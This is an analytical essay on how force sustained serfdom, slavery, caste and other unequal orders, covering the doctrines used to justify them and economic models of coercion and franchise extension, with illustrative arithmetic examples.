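The English government tried coercion. In June 1349, with the plague still spreading, it ordered that wages return to their old level, and in 1351 Parliament reinforced the order with the Statute of Labourers. Workers had to accept annual contracts, the able-bodied unemployed had to take work, and people could not leave their home district if there was work there. Offenders faced fines, the stocks or prison. Yet a carpenter's daily pay rose from 3 pence in the early 1340s to 4.3 pence in the early 1370s, and that of a thatcher and his mate rose from 3.5 to 5.7 pence.

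In *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death*, Mark Bailey (2024) traces much of the failure to the people who had to enforce the law. The government had very few officials and relied on unpaid local jurors to report offenders. Jurors did so for a few years in the 1350s, when the fines reduced their community's tax bill, but enforcement weakened after the tax relief ended. Bailey also searched the records of eight manors whose lords ran their own courts, and found no labour offences in seven of them. Over half a century, the eighth, Brandon in Suffolk, charged 13 people with leaving at harvest time, 11 of them on one occasion.

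Employers' interests were probably divided too. Domar suggests that lords who had lost most of their peasants would have welcomed newcomers from other estates, while those who had lost few wanted movement stopped. A lord short of peasants had reason to take in a neighbour's runaways.

Raven, in *Servile migration and seigniorial reaction in England*, describes the older view that lords responded to the plague by using their powers over serfs more harshly. According to a review of Bailey's *The Decline of Serfdom in Late Medieval England* (2014), Bailey disagrees and argues that serfdom had collapsed as a way of holding land by about 1380, because lords who could not find tenants on servile terms leased the land for money. The reviewer wonders why the rebels of 1381 were then so angry about serfdom, and would like to see the same research done in regions where serfdom was more firmly established.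 Bailey's evidence on the labour laws is stronger, because he counted the courts where nothing happened as well as the striking cases.

### Why eastern Europe went the other way

The eastern laws came later and were better enforced. The encyclopedia article *Serfdom* dates the first Polish limits on peasant movement to 1496, and by 1540 Polish peasants could not leave without their lord's permission. Brandenburg forbade unauthorised migration in 1538, and a Russian law code of 1649 finished binding millions of peasants into serfdom. The local lord was also the prosecutor, judge and jailer, as Macmillan's *The Return of Serfdom in the East* puts it, and no royal official stood between him and the peasant.

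*Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) describes how serfdom was enforced in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. A serf needed the lord's consent to move even to another village on the same estate. The state required lords to return one another's runaways, and anyone who helped a runaway could also be punished. Collective liability led serfs to help enforce the system whether or not they believed in it. They reported neighbours who left illegally, because those who stayed had to do the missing person's work. Russian villages had a similar reason to stop people leaving, since the whole community owed the taxes of anyone who went.

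Bohemian lords had to make sure that serfs turned up for forced labour and worked acceptably, so they used them for simple tasks that were easy to watch and paid wages for work that needed care. In 1680 the burdens on serfs set off a general uprising, and the lords needed the state's help to put it down.

Peters argues in *Government Finance and Imposition of Serfdom after the Black Death* that serfdom went against the sovereign's interests and spread where nobles had the power to insist on it, especially where the sovereign had few other ways to pay for war. Serfdom therefore depended on bargaining among the powerful as well as on the number of peasants. In Russia it lasted until 1861, when the state ended it by decree (Dennison 2024, *To the manor bound*).

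In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) built a model in which a labour shortage can increase or reduce coercion, depending on which of two effects is larger. Scarce labour means smaller harvests and higher prices, which makes each worker's effort more valuable and coercion more attractive. It also raises the wages a runaway could earn elsewhere, which makes coercion less attractive.

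Suppose that before the plague a worker's output is worth 100 and a free worker in town earns 50, a gap of 50. After the plague, an English worker's output is worth 110 and the town wage is 80, so the gap narrows to 30 and coercion declines. In Poland, which has few towns and sells grain to western Europe, output is worth 140 and the town wage is 60, so the gap widens to 80 and coercion increases. The numbers are invented, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest roughly these reasons for the difference between the two regions.

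In the model, employers use less coercion on workers who have better alternatives, even though a worker who wants to leave is harder to hold. The employer pays a wage only when the work succeeds, which happens more often the harder the worker tries. Spending on "guns", which stands for every means of coercion from guards to courts that favor the employer, leaves the worker worse off if he refuses the job, so he accepts a lower wage. Each unit of guns lowers the wage by one coin. That saves the employer 0.9 coins on average if the worker succeeds 90 percent of the time, but only half a coin if he succeeds half the time, so guns are worth more to an employer who wants hard work. A worker with good alternatives requires higher pay for that effort, so the employer settles for less effort and buys fewer guns.

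The employer goes on buying guns until one more unit would cost as much as it saved:

cost of one more unit of guns = probability that the work succeeds

If *g* units of guns cost 0.05 × *g*² coins, the employer buys 9 units for the hard worker and 5 for the other. Coercion in this model always leaves the employer and worker with less combined, because guns use up resources just to move income from one to the other, but it can still make the employer richer.

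Historians had largely dismissed Domar because serfdom declined in some countries and grew in others after similar losses from the plague. Klein and colleagues compared Bohemian villages under the same laws in 1757 and found that lords extracted modestly more forced labour where there was more land per worker. Domar seems to have been right that landlords want forced labour when workers are scarce, but we can infer little from that about whether they will get it.

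### Slavery in the American South

The American South fitted Domar's theory so easily that he wondered whether a theory was needed to explain slavery there. The region had vast fertile land, valuable crops and too few people willing to grow them for wages. By 1860, slaveholders there held nearly four million people in slavery, and enslaved people were the majority in South Carolina and Mississippi. Only about a quarter of white families in the slave states owned slaves.

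Sally Hadden's *Slave Patrols* (2001) describes the groups of white men, including many who owned no slaves, who did much of the everyday enforcement of slavery. They rode the roads at night, checked passes, searched cabins for weapons and broke up gatherings, and they could whip enslaved people they found away from home without permission. Men often tried to avoid patrol duty because it was a nuisance, but white Southerners shared a fear of revolt and a belief in their own racial superiority.

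The law supported the owner almost without limit. In *State v. Mann* (1829), North Carolina's supreme court overturned the conviction of a man who had shot a hired slave, Lydia, as she ran from a whipping. Judge Thomas Ruffin held that the master's power "must be absolute". The federal Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 extended enforcement to the free states, where officials could order bystanders to help capture alleged fugitives. It paid the commissioner who heard a case $10 if he sent the alleged fugitive south and $5 if he did not.

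Owners could also punish enslaved people by selling them, which brought in money. In *Soul by Soul* (1999), Walter Johnson estimates that there were about two-thirds of a million sales between states in the decades before the Civil War, and that a quarter of them broke up a first marriage. An owner who threatened to sell a child could control both parents without touching them.

How much violence slavery required depends partly on how you count it. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman counted about 160 whippings over two years in the diary of Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana planter, and reported a rate of 0.7 per worker per year. The historian Herbert Gutman replied that the same figures meant someone was whipped every four or five days. Gutman's figure is more useful for judging the threat workers lived under, because every worker on the plantation would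 have known about the whippings.

Fogel and Engerman also found that slave plantations were productive, but this does not show that slavery was efficient. Even an inefficient system could have been profitable for the owners. Suppose, adapting a calculation by Domar, that a free worker produces 120 a year and costs 80 in wages, while a slave produces 90 and costs 30 to keep. Using the slave lowers national output by 30 but raises the owner's profit from 40 to 60, so the owner has no financial reason to free the slave.

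To keep slavery secure, several states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, which limited the work they could do for their owners. Above all, slaveholders relied on enslaved people having nowhere safe to run. Once Union armies came close enough during the Civil War, perhaps half a million people escaped to them.

### Making people work and keeping people out

Spartan citizens, eastern lords and Southern planters all needed the labor of the people they oppressed, and used force to make them work and stop them from leaving. People can also use force to exclude others whose work they do not want, which makes the balance of power very different.

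English landlords did both within two centuries. After the plague, they wanted to stop labourers from leaving. By the sixteenth century, many wanted to raise sheep, which need a lot of land and few workers, so they wanted their tenants gone. Domar mentions Thomas More's complaint about sheep devouring men. The evicted tenants were free to move, but that freedom was of little use to them without land.

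The sociologist Erik Olin Wright made the distinction central to his definition of exploitation in *Class Counts* (1997). Exploiters depend on the effort of the people they exploit, which gives those people some power and gives the exploiters a reason to keep them alive. Wright contrasts this with European settlers in North America, who wanted the land and had little use for the labour of the people already on it. An owner who takes 50 sacks a year from a worker loses those 50 sacks if the worker dies or goes on strike. If the owner no longer wants the work but gives the same person 5 sacks a year to live on, he saves those 5 sacks if that person dies.

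In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer who wants no labor uses no guns. This is only partly reassuring, because the model covers guns used to make people accept jobs, not guns used to keep people without jobs out of fields and warehouses. Exclusion might involve less daily cruelty than slavery, with no overseer and no pass to show, but it could still leave people with no means of living. People without jobs could not strike, though they could still riot, at least if the guards were human and might refuse to shoot.

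A government can use both kinds of force on the same population. Apartheid South Africa admitted Black workers to white cities while employers needed them and removed many of those it considered surplus to rural "homelands".

### How much force leaves unexplained

Even people who cannot leave or rebel rarely do everything their masters want. The political scientist James C. Scott lived in a Malaysian rice village from 1978 to 1980 and described its class relations in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Poor villagers worked slowly, stole grain, pretended not to understand and ruined the reputations of stingy farmers. If 100 labourers each do 10 percent less work, the landowner loses the equivalent of ten workers and has no ringleader to punish. Coerced workers have an extra reason to do their jobs badly. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, masters use more coercion on workers who are more useful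 to them.

These methods had limits. Combine harvesters had recently taken over much of the harvest, and poor families had lost wages they relied on. Women who transplanted rice by hand tried to boycott the farmers who hired the machines, but gave up when they realized those farmers could bring in workers from outside.

Scott's evidence counts against the view that force alone keeps an unequal order in place, because much of the struggle he saw was over reputation and custom, with violence in the background. But it does not support the idea that the poor accept their position either, since the villagers were respectful to rich farmers in public and scathing about them in private. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott argued that historians often mistake such public deference for consent because private conversations leave few records.

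Caste in India is the most disputed example of an unequal order said to have lasted with little violence. The French anthropologist Louis Dumont argued in *Homo Hierarchicus* (1966) that it rested on shared ideas of purity rather than power. Michael Moffatt, who studied an untouchable community in Tamil Nadu, reported in 1979 that its members ranked one another by much the same standards that others used against them. People who accept a ranking may obey it even when nobody is watching.

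Violence often followed when people at the bottom disobeyed. In 1927, B. R. Ambedkar, a lawyer from an untouchable caste, led a few thousand people to drink from a public water tank at Mahad that the town had officially opened to them. Upper-caste men attacked them with sticks. In 1968, at Kilvenmani in Tamil Nadu, landlords' men burned 44 people to death, mostly women and children from untouchable families, during a dispute over farm wages. We can't infer from these cases how often fear made people obey in quieter centuries, but they make it hard to assume that people who obeyed agreed with the order.

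The economist George Akerlof showed in 1976 that a caste order could last without shared belief or violence. Suppose a shopkeeper would earn 20 more a month by hiring someone from an excluded caste, but would lose 100 because his customers would leave. The customers may not care whom he hires, but they leave because anyone who keeps buying from him risks a boycott too. Each person enforces the rule out of fear of the others, much as subjects in Hume's account may obey because of what they presume other people think. Such an order could collapse quickly if enough people broke the rule together and went unpunished, which may be why drinking water at Mahad provoked a riot.

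## How rulers justified unequal rights

Most people who held others down by force also claimed a right to do it. Greek masters could appeal to a theory of natural slaves, medieval lords to a divine plan for society, and planters in the American South to a theory of race. Many readers today suspect that these justifications were only pretexts and that the unequal rights rested on force.

The phrase can mean any of three things:

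- The origin claim: force created the inequality, and the doctrine came later.
- The dependence claim: people would not have accepted the doctrine without force behind it.
- The falsity claim: the doctrine is false, or the people who taught it did not believe it.

The origin and dependence claims can both be true while the falsity claim is wrong. Suppose a lord posts guards to keep villagers away from a well. Years later he announces that the water is poisonous, and he beats anyone who doubts it. He used force before he gave this reason, and the villagers would not have believed him without the force. But the water may still be poisonous, and someone would have to test it to find out.

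Force has also spread doctrines that most people now accept. The Fourteenth Amendment to the American Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. After the Civil War, ten of the eleven former Confederate states refused to ratify it. Congress then put them under military rule and made ratification a condition of regaining their seats in Congress. Most white Southerners accepted legal equality on paper because an army had beaten them, and few people today see that as an argument against legal equality.

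Centuries of agreement that some people are born to serve are poor evidence that this is true if disagreeing was dangerous. A visitor likewise learns nothing from the villagers' agreement that the water is poisonous if they would have said so whether or not it was. But weak evidence for a belief doesn't show that it is false, so we still have to look at what each doctrine claimed.

### Natural slaves

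Aristotle gave the best-known ancient defence of slavery in *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC. He argued that in any whole made of parts, the better part should rule the worse, as the soul rules the body. He claimed that some people can follow reasoning but cannot reason for themselves, so they are slaves by nature and slavery is "both expedient and right" for them. He thought men should rule women for a similar reason.

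He also reported that some of his contemporaries disagreed, arguing that slavery was unjust because only law separated slaves from free people. Many jurists attacked the custom of enslaving captives in war because they hated the idea that greater strength could make one person another's slave.

Aristotle conceded much to these critics. He admitted that a war might be unjust, and that the victors might capture and sell people of the highest rank. He thought nature intends slaves to have bodies built for labour and free men to have bodies suited to politics, but acknowledged that "the opposite often happens". He also wrote that master and slave have no common interest where slavery rests only on law and force.

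Aristotle held that slavery was just only for people who could not reason for themselves, and by this standard much of the slavery around him was wrong. Greeks got slaves through war, piracy and trade, and no buyer tested whether a captive could reason. Aristotle also advised masters to offer every slave freedom as a reward, which seems inconsistent with his claim that such people were better off enslaved. Greeks had kept slaves for centuries before anyone wrote such a theory, so it can hardly have been their reason for starting. He also wrote that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, which implies that slavery depended on the tools available as well as on anyone's nature.

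The words of one critic, the orator Alcidamas, survive. Around 370 BC, after the Theban army had freed Messenia from Sparta, he said that god had left everyone free and that nature had made nobody a slave. The most famous Greek statement against slavery therefore also followed military action, though it was just as true beforehand.

### Three orders and a royal father

In the early eleventh century, two bishops in northern France, Adalbero of Laon and Gerard of Cambrai, described society as three orders: people who pray, people who fight and people who work. They said each order depended on the other two, with peasants supplying food and labour in return for prayers and protection. They concluded that God wanted everyone to keep to their place.

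Gerard had a stake in this, since he spent decades in conflict with Walter, who commanded the castle at Arras. The historian Vanderputten reads Gerard's speech on the three orders as a staunch defence of bishops' authority. Georges Duby's book on the subject also connects such texts to the clergy's political concerns. *The Reordering of Society in Medieval Provence* (Weinberger, 1992) calls Duby's book the most elaborate and controversial study of the idea. But Adalbero was surprisingly frank about how much lords depended on workers. He wrote that no free man could live without serfs, and that the lord who thinks he feeds his serf in fact eats what the serf provides.

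Whether peasants got a fair exchange is a factual question. The economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued in 1971 that serfdom in western Europe was essentially a contract, in which peasants exchanged labour for protection and justice. Critics replied that both parties to a contract must be able to refuse it, and that lords mostly protected peasants from other lords. The critics are probably right, but their case depends on what peasants received and could refuse, not on how lordship began.

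Robert Filmer defended kings by comparing them to fathers. He wrote *Patriarcha* before the English Civil War, and royalists printed it in 1680, long after his death. He argued that nobody is born free, because every child is born under a parent's authority. He believed that God gave Adam this authority over his descendants and that kings now held it. He concluded that subjects cannot choose or remove their king, just as children cannot choose their father.

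John Locke replied in 1689 that even if Adam had been a king, nobody knows who his heir is. Rousseau made the same point in *The Social Contract* in 1762, joking that since he too descended from Adam, a check of the records might show that he was the rightful king of the human race. Filmer had seen this difficulty and answered that God decides who holds power, so subjects owe obedience to whoever is on the throne, however he got there. This preserved the king's claim to obedience but defeated the argument from inheritance, because a successful usurper then has as good a right as any heir.

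### Slavery as a "positive good"

Virginia's planters had held slaves for well over a century before American politicians argued at length that slavery was good. In 1820, Thomas Jefferson compared slavery to holding a wolf by the ear, and said that justice was in one scale and self-preservation in the other. He thought slavery was unjust, yet he held hundreds of people in it over his life, evidently without needing a doctrine that justified it.

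PBS's *James Henry Hammond advocates slavery* describes how, in the decades before the Civil War, defenders of slavery moved from calling it a necessary evil to calling it a positive good. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, made the change explicit in an 1837 speech, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Slavery a Positive Good*. He argued that in every wealthy and civilised society, one part of the community had lived on the labour of another. Other societies, he said, had taken that labour by "brute force and gross superstition", or later by clever fiscal tricks. He claimed that the South took it more directly and more kindly, since a sick or elderly slave was better off than a pauper in a European poorhouse. He concluded that where two races so different lived together, slavery was good for both.

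According to an introduction to Calhoun's *Slavery as a Positive Good*, Southerners developed this new defence of slavery partly in response to abolitionists and partly to Nat Turner's rebellion of 1831, in which enslaved Virginians killed more than fifty white people.

James Henry Hammond, another South Carolina senator, gave a cruder version in his 1858 speech *Cotton is king*. He told the Senate that every society needs a class to do the drudgery, or it would have no other class to lead "progress, civilization, and refinement". He compared this class to a mudsill, the lowest beam of a house, which lies on the ground. He said the work took little intelligence and the South had found an inferior race to do it. Northern factory hands, he argued, were slaves in all but name, but were more dangerous because they were white, were as able as their employers, and could vote. If they learned that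 the ballot-box was stronger than "an army with banners", they would divide up the property. When he asked how Northerners would like it if the South sent agitators to teach their workers this, Senator Wilson and others called back, "Send them along."

Even if somebody has to do the drudgery, the same people need not do it all their lives, or without pay or rights. To justify that, Hammond relied on a claim of racial inferiority, saying that slaves were too weak in intellect ever to cause trouble. But the South's laws against teaching slaves to read would have been unnecessary if slaves could not learn. The slaveholders' own conduct is therefore evidence that the claim was false, and it would be equally strong evidence if slavery had begun peacefully.

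### Husbands and wives

Under the English doctrine of coverture, a woman lost most of her separate legal existence when she married. The jurist William Blackstone explained in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) that this was because husband and wife were one person in law. A wife therefore could not normally make contracts, sue without her husband or keep her own earnings. Blackstone thought most of these restrictions were for her protection.

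In an 1820 essay on government, the philosopher James Mill used a similar premise to exclude women from voting. He argued that their fathers' or husbands' interests included their own, so a separate vote would add nothing. But many women had neither a father nor a husband. The law already let widows and single women own land and make contracts, and by Mill's reasoning it should also have let them vote. New Jersey let unmarried women with enough property vote from 1776 until 1807, when its legislature limited the vote to white men. In England, the Reform Act of 1832 gave its new votes only to men.

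### What strength can and cannot prove

Rousseau argued that strength does not create a right to obedience. If a lord with 20 guards had that right because he could make 1,000 villagers obey him, then 200 villagers who overpowered him would acquire it, and each villager's duty to obey would end the moment he could safely disobey. Such a duty adds nothing to the fact that the villager has no choice, so Rousseau concluded that the word "right" means nothing here. He pointed out that you have no duty to give a robber your purse if you could keep it, even though the robber's pistol is also a power.

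In 1789, the French priest Emmanuel Sieyès turned this reasoning against nobles who traced their privileges to the Frankish conquest of Gaul. He wrote that the common people were now the stronger side and could send the conquerors' descendants back to the forests of Franconia.

Rousseau's argument works well against anyone who gives strength as the reason to obey. It does not refute most of the doctrines above, because they gave other reasons, but it does apply to Filmer's when he defends obedience to whoever holds the throne. Against the theory of natural slaves, Rousseau also had to argue that Aristotle had mistaken the effect for the cause. People born into slavery may look fit only for slavery because slavery has made them so. Rousseau also treated the legitimacy of power as a separate question from its history. He said he did not know how people had lost their original freedom, but thought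 he could explain what would make their condition legitimate.

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill responded to opponents who argued that men had ruled women everywhere, so the arrangement must suit human nature. He answered that nobody had ever tried anything else. Men had started with greater physical strength, and lawmakers then turned "a mere physical fact into a legal right". The custom therefore reflected men's strength and was no evidence of what worked best. Mill added that people call a thing unnatural when they merely aren't used to it. Foreigners could hardly believe that a queen reigned in England, while the English were used to having a queen but thought women in Parliament unnatural.

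Mill knew that this did not complete his case. "I have not yet shown that it is a wrong system," he wrote, and he gave separate reasons. One, like the point about teaching slaves to read, is that nobody would need a law to keep women out of jobs they really could not do. No law says that only strong men may be blacksmiths, because weak men can earn more doing something else.

His history is less reliable than his logic. He asserts that in early times most men and all women were slaves, but anthropologists have since described many foraging peoples who kept no slaves. His argument holds without that claim, because it requires only that men had more power than women when they made the laws and that they never compared the results with an alternative.

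Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, was more interested in what makes rulers give way. In 1857 he gave his speech *West India Emancipation* in Canandaigua, New York, to a crowd that the Frederick Douglass Papers Project describes as largely Black and numbering more than a thousand. "Power concedes nothing without a demand," he told them, and the oppressed set the limits of tyranny by how much they will endure. If he was right, a planter's safety depended less on how well he could justify slavery than on whether the people he enslaved resisted.

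Douglass thought, however, that the struggle could be moral, physical or both. He believed that Britain had ended slavery in the West Indies mainly for humane reasons, but that the slaves' uprisings had helped. William Wilberforce and his allies showed Parliament that slavery was wrong, and the rebels showed that it was also dangerous, which gave Parliament a reason to act sooner. But slavery would have been just as wrong on an island where nobody rebelled.

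### Who believed the doctrines

The dependence claim is about belief, and few of these doctrines were aimed at the people who had most reason to reject them. Adalbero wrote in Latin for a king, and Calhoun and Hammond spoke to other senators. Their audiences were closer to the guards in Hume's argument, whose opinion a ruler depends on, than to the serfs and slaves.

Enslaved people sometimes rejected sermons on obedience. Charles Colcock Jones, a white missionary in Georgia, recalled that when he cited Saint Paul to condemn running away in an 1833 sermon, half of his congregation walked out. Mill thought women differed from other subject groups because men wanted their affection as well as their obedience. In his view, men had therefore used women's whole education to teach them submission. Each wife also lived under her master's eye, with little chance to organize with other wives.

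The psychologists Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto set out social dominance theory in *Social Dominance* (1999). They argue that group hierarchies last partly because of "legitimizing myths", widely shared beliefs that make inequality seem justified. The term refers to how people use a belief, so a legitimizing myth may be true or false.

They measure support for hierarchy by asking people how much they agree with statements, for example that some groups are simply inferior to others. In 1994 they and two colleagues reported results from 13 samples of American students, nearly 2,000 people. Scores correlated with anti-Black racism at about 0.55 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is a large correlation for psychology, though some of it may come from the wording, since agreeing that some groups are inferior is already close to racism.

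Members of dominant groups tend to score higher, seemingly in part because of their position. Serge Guimond and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned French students to a dominant or a less dominant position, and those in the dominant one then expressed more support for hierarchy and more prejudice. In this small laboratory setting, power came first and the belief second, as in the origin claim. The belief can also come first. Nour Kteily, Sidanius and Shana Levin (2011) followed students at a Californian university for four years and found that early support for hierarchy predicted later prejudice.

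John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994 that people want to see the existing order as fair even when it harms them or their own group. They called this system justification. Some of the evidence comes from a website where Brian Nosek, Banaji and Anthony Greenwald (2002) tested several hundred thousand volunteers. When asked directly, Black volunteers strongly preferred Black people to white people, by about 0.8 standard deviations. In a timed sorting task, they were slightly quicker to pair good words with white people than with Black people, by about 0.16 standard deviations. Psychologists still dispute whether this task measures what people like or only which associations they have met most often.

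Kristin Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay (2010) tested whether people defend a social system more when they cannot leave it. Canadians who read that emigration would become harder were more likely than others to attribute inequality between men and women to real differences rather than unfairness. If this holds generally, laws that tied serfs to the land may also have made them more inclined to defend the system that bound them. But the samples were small, and reading an article about emigration is much milder than being legally tied to the land.

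The strongest version of system justification theory predicts that the worst-off defend the system most, because they have the greatest need to accept it. Jost and colleagues (2003) found some support for this in five American surveys. Low-income people were more likely than high-income people to say that large pay differences are necessary to make people work hard, and poorer Latinos trusted government officials more than richer Latinos did.

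Larger tests have gone against the prediction. Mark Brandt (2013) examined three sets of surveys from the United States and many other countries, with 151,794 respondents. The effect was usually close to zero or the reverse of what the theory predicted, with higher-status people more likely to see the system as legitimate. Brandt and colleagues (2020) then gathered 66 new samples from 30 countries, with 12,788 people. Again, those who placed themselves higher in society thought it more legitimate, and none of the eight factors the researchers tested reversed the relationship. In an experiment by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White (2018), telling Americans about high income inequality did not make them more inclined to defend the system.

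Supporters of the theory can reply that the disadvantaged do not have to defend the system more than everyone else does, only more than their own interests explain. Many of them do express some support. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears offer a simpler explanation, that people may back a system because they hope their own group will rise within it. Surveys so far do not clearly distinguish between these two explanations.

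None of the people in these studies were slaves or serfs, and they could answer without fear of a whipping. Still, the pattern suggests that belief in an unequal order is strongest at the top and weakens further down without disappearing. If older societies were similar, the dependence claim is roughly right about the people at the bottom, who had the most reason to doubt the order and to fear saying so. The claim is much weaker for the masters. White Southerners went on believing in Black inferiority for generations after the Union army destroyed the slavery it defended, although new laws and lynchings helped sustain the belief.

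### Holding rulers to their own reasons

A justification can also limit what a ruler can do. The historian Quentin Skinner argued in 1974 that even a politician who does not believe in the principles he professes has to act consistently with them, or he loses the benefit of professing them. If a king says he rules as a father, for example, his subjects can judge him by how a father should act.

Under the doctrine of the three orders, nobles held their privileges because they fought. Harold James, a historian at Princeton, wrote in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate that aristocratic rule lost its legitimacy once the nobles stopped fighting and retired to court. French peasants had judged their nobles by a similar standard much earlier. In 1356 the English beat the French nobility at Poitiers and captured the king, and bands of soldiers then plundered the countryside. Peasants north of Paris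 revolted two years later. According to the chronicler Jean Froissart, they said that the nobles had shamed and betrayed the kingdom. The nobles recovered within weeks and killed thousands of peasants.

Slaveholders also opened themselves to demands when they boasted of their kindness. In *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974), the historian Eugene Genovese argued that enslaved people turned this talk into claims to Sundays off, garden plots and limits on punishment. Masters often gave way on such things, but they could still sell anyone they enslaved.

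In his 1852 speech *What to the Slave is the Fourth of July?*, Frederick Douglass told his audience that they were celebrating "your National Independence". The word "your" left out the people still in slavery. The Declaration of Independence had announced that all men are created equal, and some slaveholders found this awkward enough to attack. John C. Calhoun, for example, told the Senate in 1848 that the statement was false.

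A ruler's stated duty can also help his subjects act together. The villagers who could defeat their lord need a moment when each expects the others to join in. If the lord has always said that he takes their grain because he keeps raiders out, the first raid he ignores gives them all the same complaint at the same time. In 1997 the political scientist Barry Weingast made a similar argument that a written constitutional limit on a ruler lets citizens who disagree about much else recognise the same act as a violation, so the ruler has to expect them all to resist it.

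Mill was less hopeful about stated duties that nobody could enforce. He thought rulers first felt some obligation to their inferiors after making them a promise for convenience. For many ages rulers broke such promises on the slightest provocation, he wrote, though doing so probably troubled most of their consciences. The Church could send hundreds of thousands of people on crusade and make kings give up their wives, but he noted that it tried for more than a thousand years to restrain the nobles' cruelty to their serfs, with hardly any success. In his account, the nobles held back only when stronger kings, armed townsmen and common infantry could make them.

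For a few days in 1381, English rebels had an army as well as an argument for equality. The priest John Ball asked them who had been the gentleman when Adam dug and Eve spun. He was appealing to Adam, as Filmer later would, but to argue against inherited rank. At Mile End, outside London, Richard II agreed to abolish serfdom, and his clerks wrote out charters of freedom. He cancelled them less than three weeks later, after many of the rebels had gone home and his own troops had gathered.

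## How excluded groups gained rights

People who threaten a ruler into making a promise cannot keep up the threat forever. This problem defeated the rebels of 1381, and it is the starting point of the best-known economic theory of how ordinary people won the vote.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argued that the rich men who controlled nineteenth-century parliaments gave poorer men the vote because the rich expected to lose more in a revolution than through the taxes these new voters were likely to impose. In Britain, for example, taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson developed their argument further in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006).

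### When revolt pays

Suppose a country has 20 rich people, 80 poor people and a total income of 1,000 coins a year. The rich receive 600 coins, a share of 0.6, which Acemoglu and Robinson call θ. The poor receive the other 400, or 5 coins each. If the poor revolted, they would take everything, but the fighting would destroy a share μ of the economy, say 0.4. The poor would divide the remaining 600 coins and have 7.5 each, so they would gain by revolting.

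In general, the poor receive a share 1 − θ of income now and would receive 1 − μ after a revolt. The same number of people divide the money in both cases, so their number cancels out, and revolt pays when

1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ

This is the revolution constraint. When it binds, the rich can no longer do as they like, even if they hold every public office. In the example, they must give up at least 200 coins a year, or 0.6 − 0.4 of national income, to leave the poor as well off as a revolt would. The rich keep 400 coins, whereas a revolt would leave them with nothing. If a revolt would destroy 0.7 of the economy, the poor would get only 300 coins from it, less than the 400 they already have, and the rich could safely ignore them. AI could increase both the rich's share of income, by moving income to owners, and the share of the economy a revolt would destroy, by giving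 owners guards who never desert.

Even when the poor would gain as a group from a revolt, each of them may be better off not joining. If fighting is as bad for a villager as losing 1 coin, and he will get his 7.5 coins after a victory whether he fought or not, he would rather leave the fighting to his neighbours. He stays at home even if he is sure the others will fight, whereas the villagers in Hume's problem stayed at home because they doubted that the others would come.

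Revolutionaries have often dealt with this by rewarding participants. Acemoglu and Robinson draw on Samuel Popkin's study of Vietnam, where the communist-led Viet Minh gave land to peasants who cooperated, although the party wanted collective farms. After the land reform, peasants in the south commonly made an effort to warn Viet Minh organisers that French soldiers were near.

Mass protest is hard to sustain. A lost war, a bad harvest or an economic depression may lead people to protest for a few months, but most of them then go back to work.

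### Why rulers give votes instead of money

While the threat lasts, the rich can offer the poor money. The poor may refuse because they do not believe the rich will keep paying once the danger passes and the reason to pay is gone. This is called a commitment problem. Traders solve it with contracts that a court enforces, but rulers control the courts, so nobody can hold them to a contract with their subjects.

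Suppose the rich in this example can transfer at most 3 coins a year to each poor person, because they would hide their income if taxes were any higher. A poor person who received the full amount every year would have 8 coins, more than the 7.5 he could get by revolting. But the rich will pay only in years when a revolt is possible. If that is one year in ten, he can expect an average of 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.3 coins in later years, so he does better to revolt while he can. If the rich give the poor the vote instead, the 80 poor people can outvote the 20 rich ones every year and set the transfer themselves, so they each get 8 coins and have no reason to revolt.

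Oddly, this means that people who pose a constant threat may never get the vote. If a revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, the poor can expect about 7.7 coins a year without voting, so they can accept the money. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest workers' movement in Europe, got a welfare state under Bismarck before it got democracy. Germany is an imperfect example because men over 25 could already vote for the national parliament, although it could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled much of the rural vote.

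Acemoglu and Robinson also had to correct their mathematics. Their 2018 correction, which has the same title as the original paper, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, revised their result on when the rich give the poor the vote rather than money. One complication in a model like theirs is that poor people who expect to get the vote at the next threat may accept money at this one, which gives the rich a reason to delay reform.

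The theory also assumes that rulers find it harder to take votes back than to stop paying. That is usually true, because voters form parties and unions that can defend their rights, but there are exceptions. France introduced votes for all men after the revolution of 1848 and took them away from 2.8 million men in 1850. In Louisiana, about 130,000 Black men were on the electoral register in 1896. By 1904, after a new state constitution had imposed literacy and property tests, there were 1,342. The right to vote depended on someone enforcing it, and the federal government had long since stopped using troops to protect Black voters in the South.

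### Soldiers and voters

Rulers may also share rights with people they need to fight for them. In *Politics*, Aristotle linked how a Greek city fought to who governed it. Where the land suited cavalry, a few rich men tended to rule, because only they could keep horses. Heavy infantry needed expensive armour, so it favoured a somewhat larger group of well-off citizens. Light troops and fleets favoured democracy, because poor men served in them. In Athens, poor citizens rowed the warships, and Aristotle thought their victory over the Persians at Salamis in 480 BC had strengthened the democracy.

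The sociologist Stanislav Andreski turned this into a general theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He called the share of the population that a state uses for war its "military participation ratio" and expected inequality to fall as the ratio rose. A king with 10,000 soldiers in a country of a million people can pay them well and neglect everyone else. If he needs 100,000, he has to worry about the loyalty of many more families.

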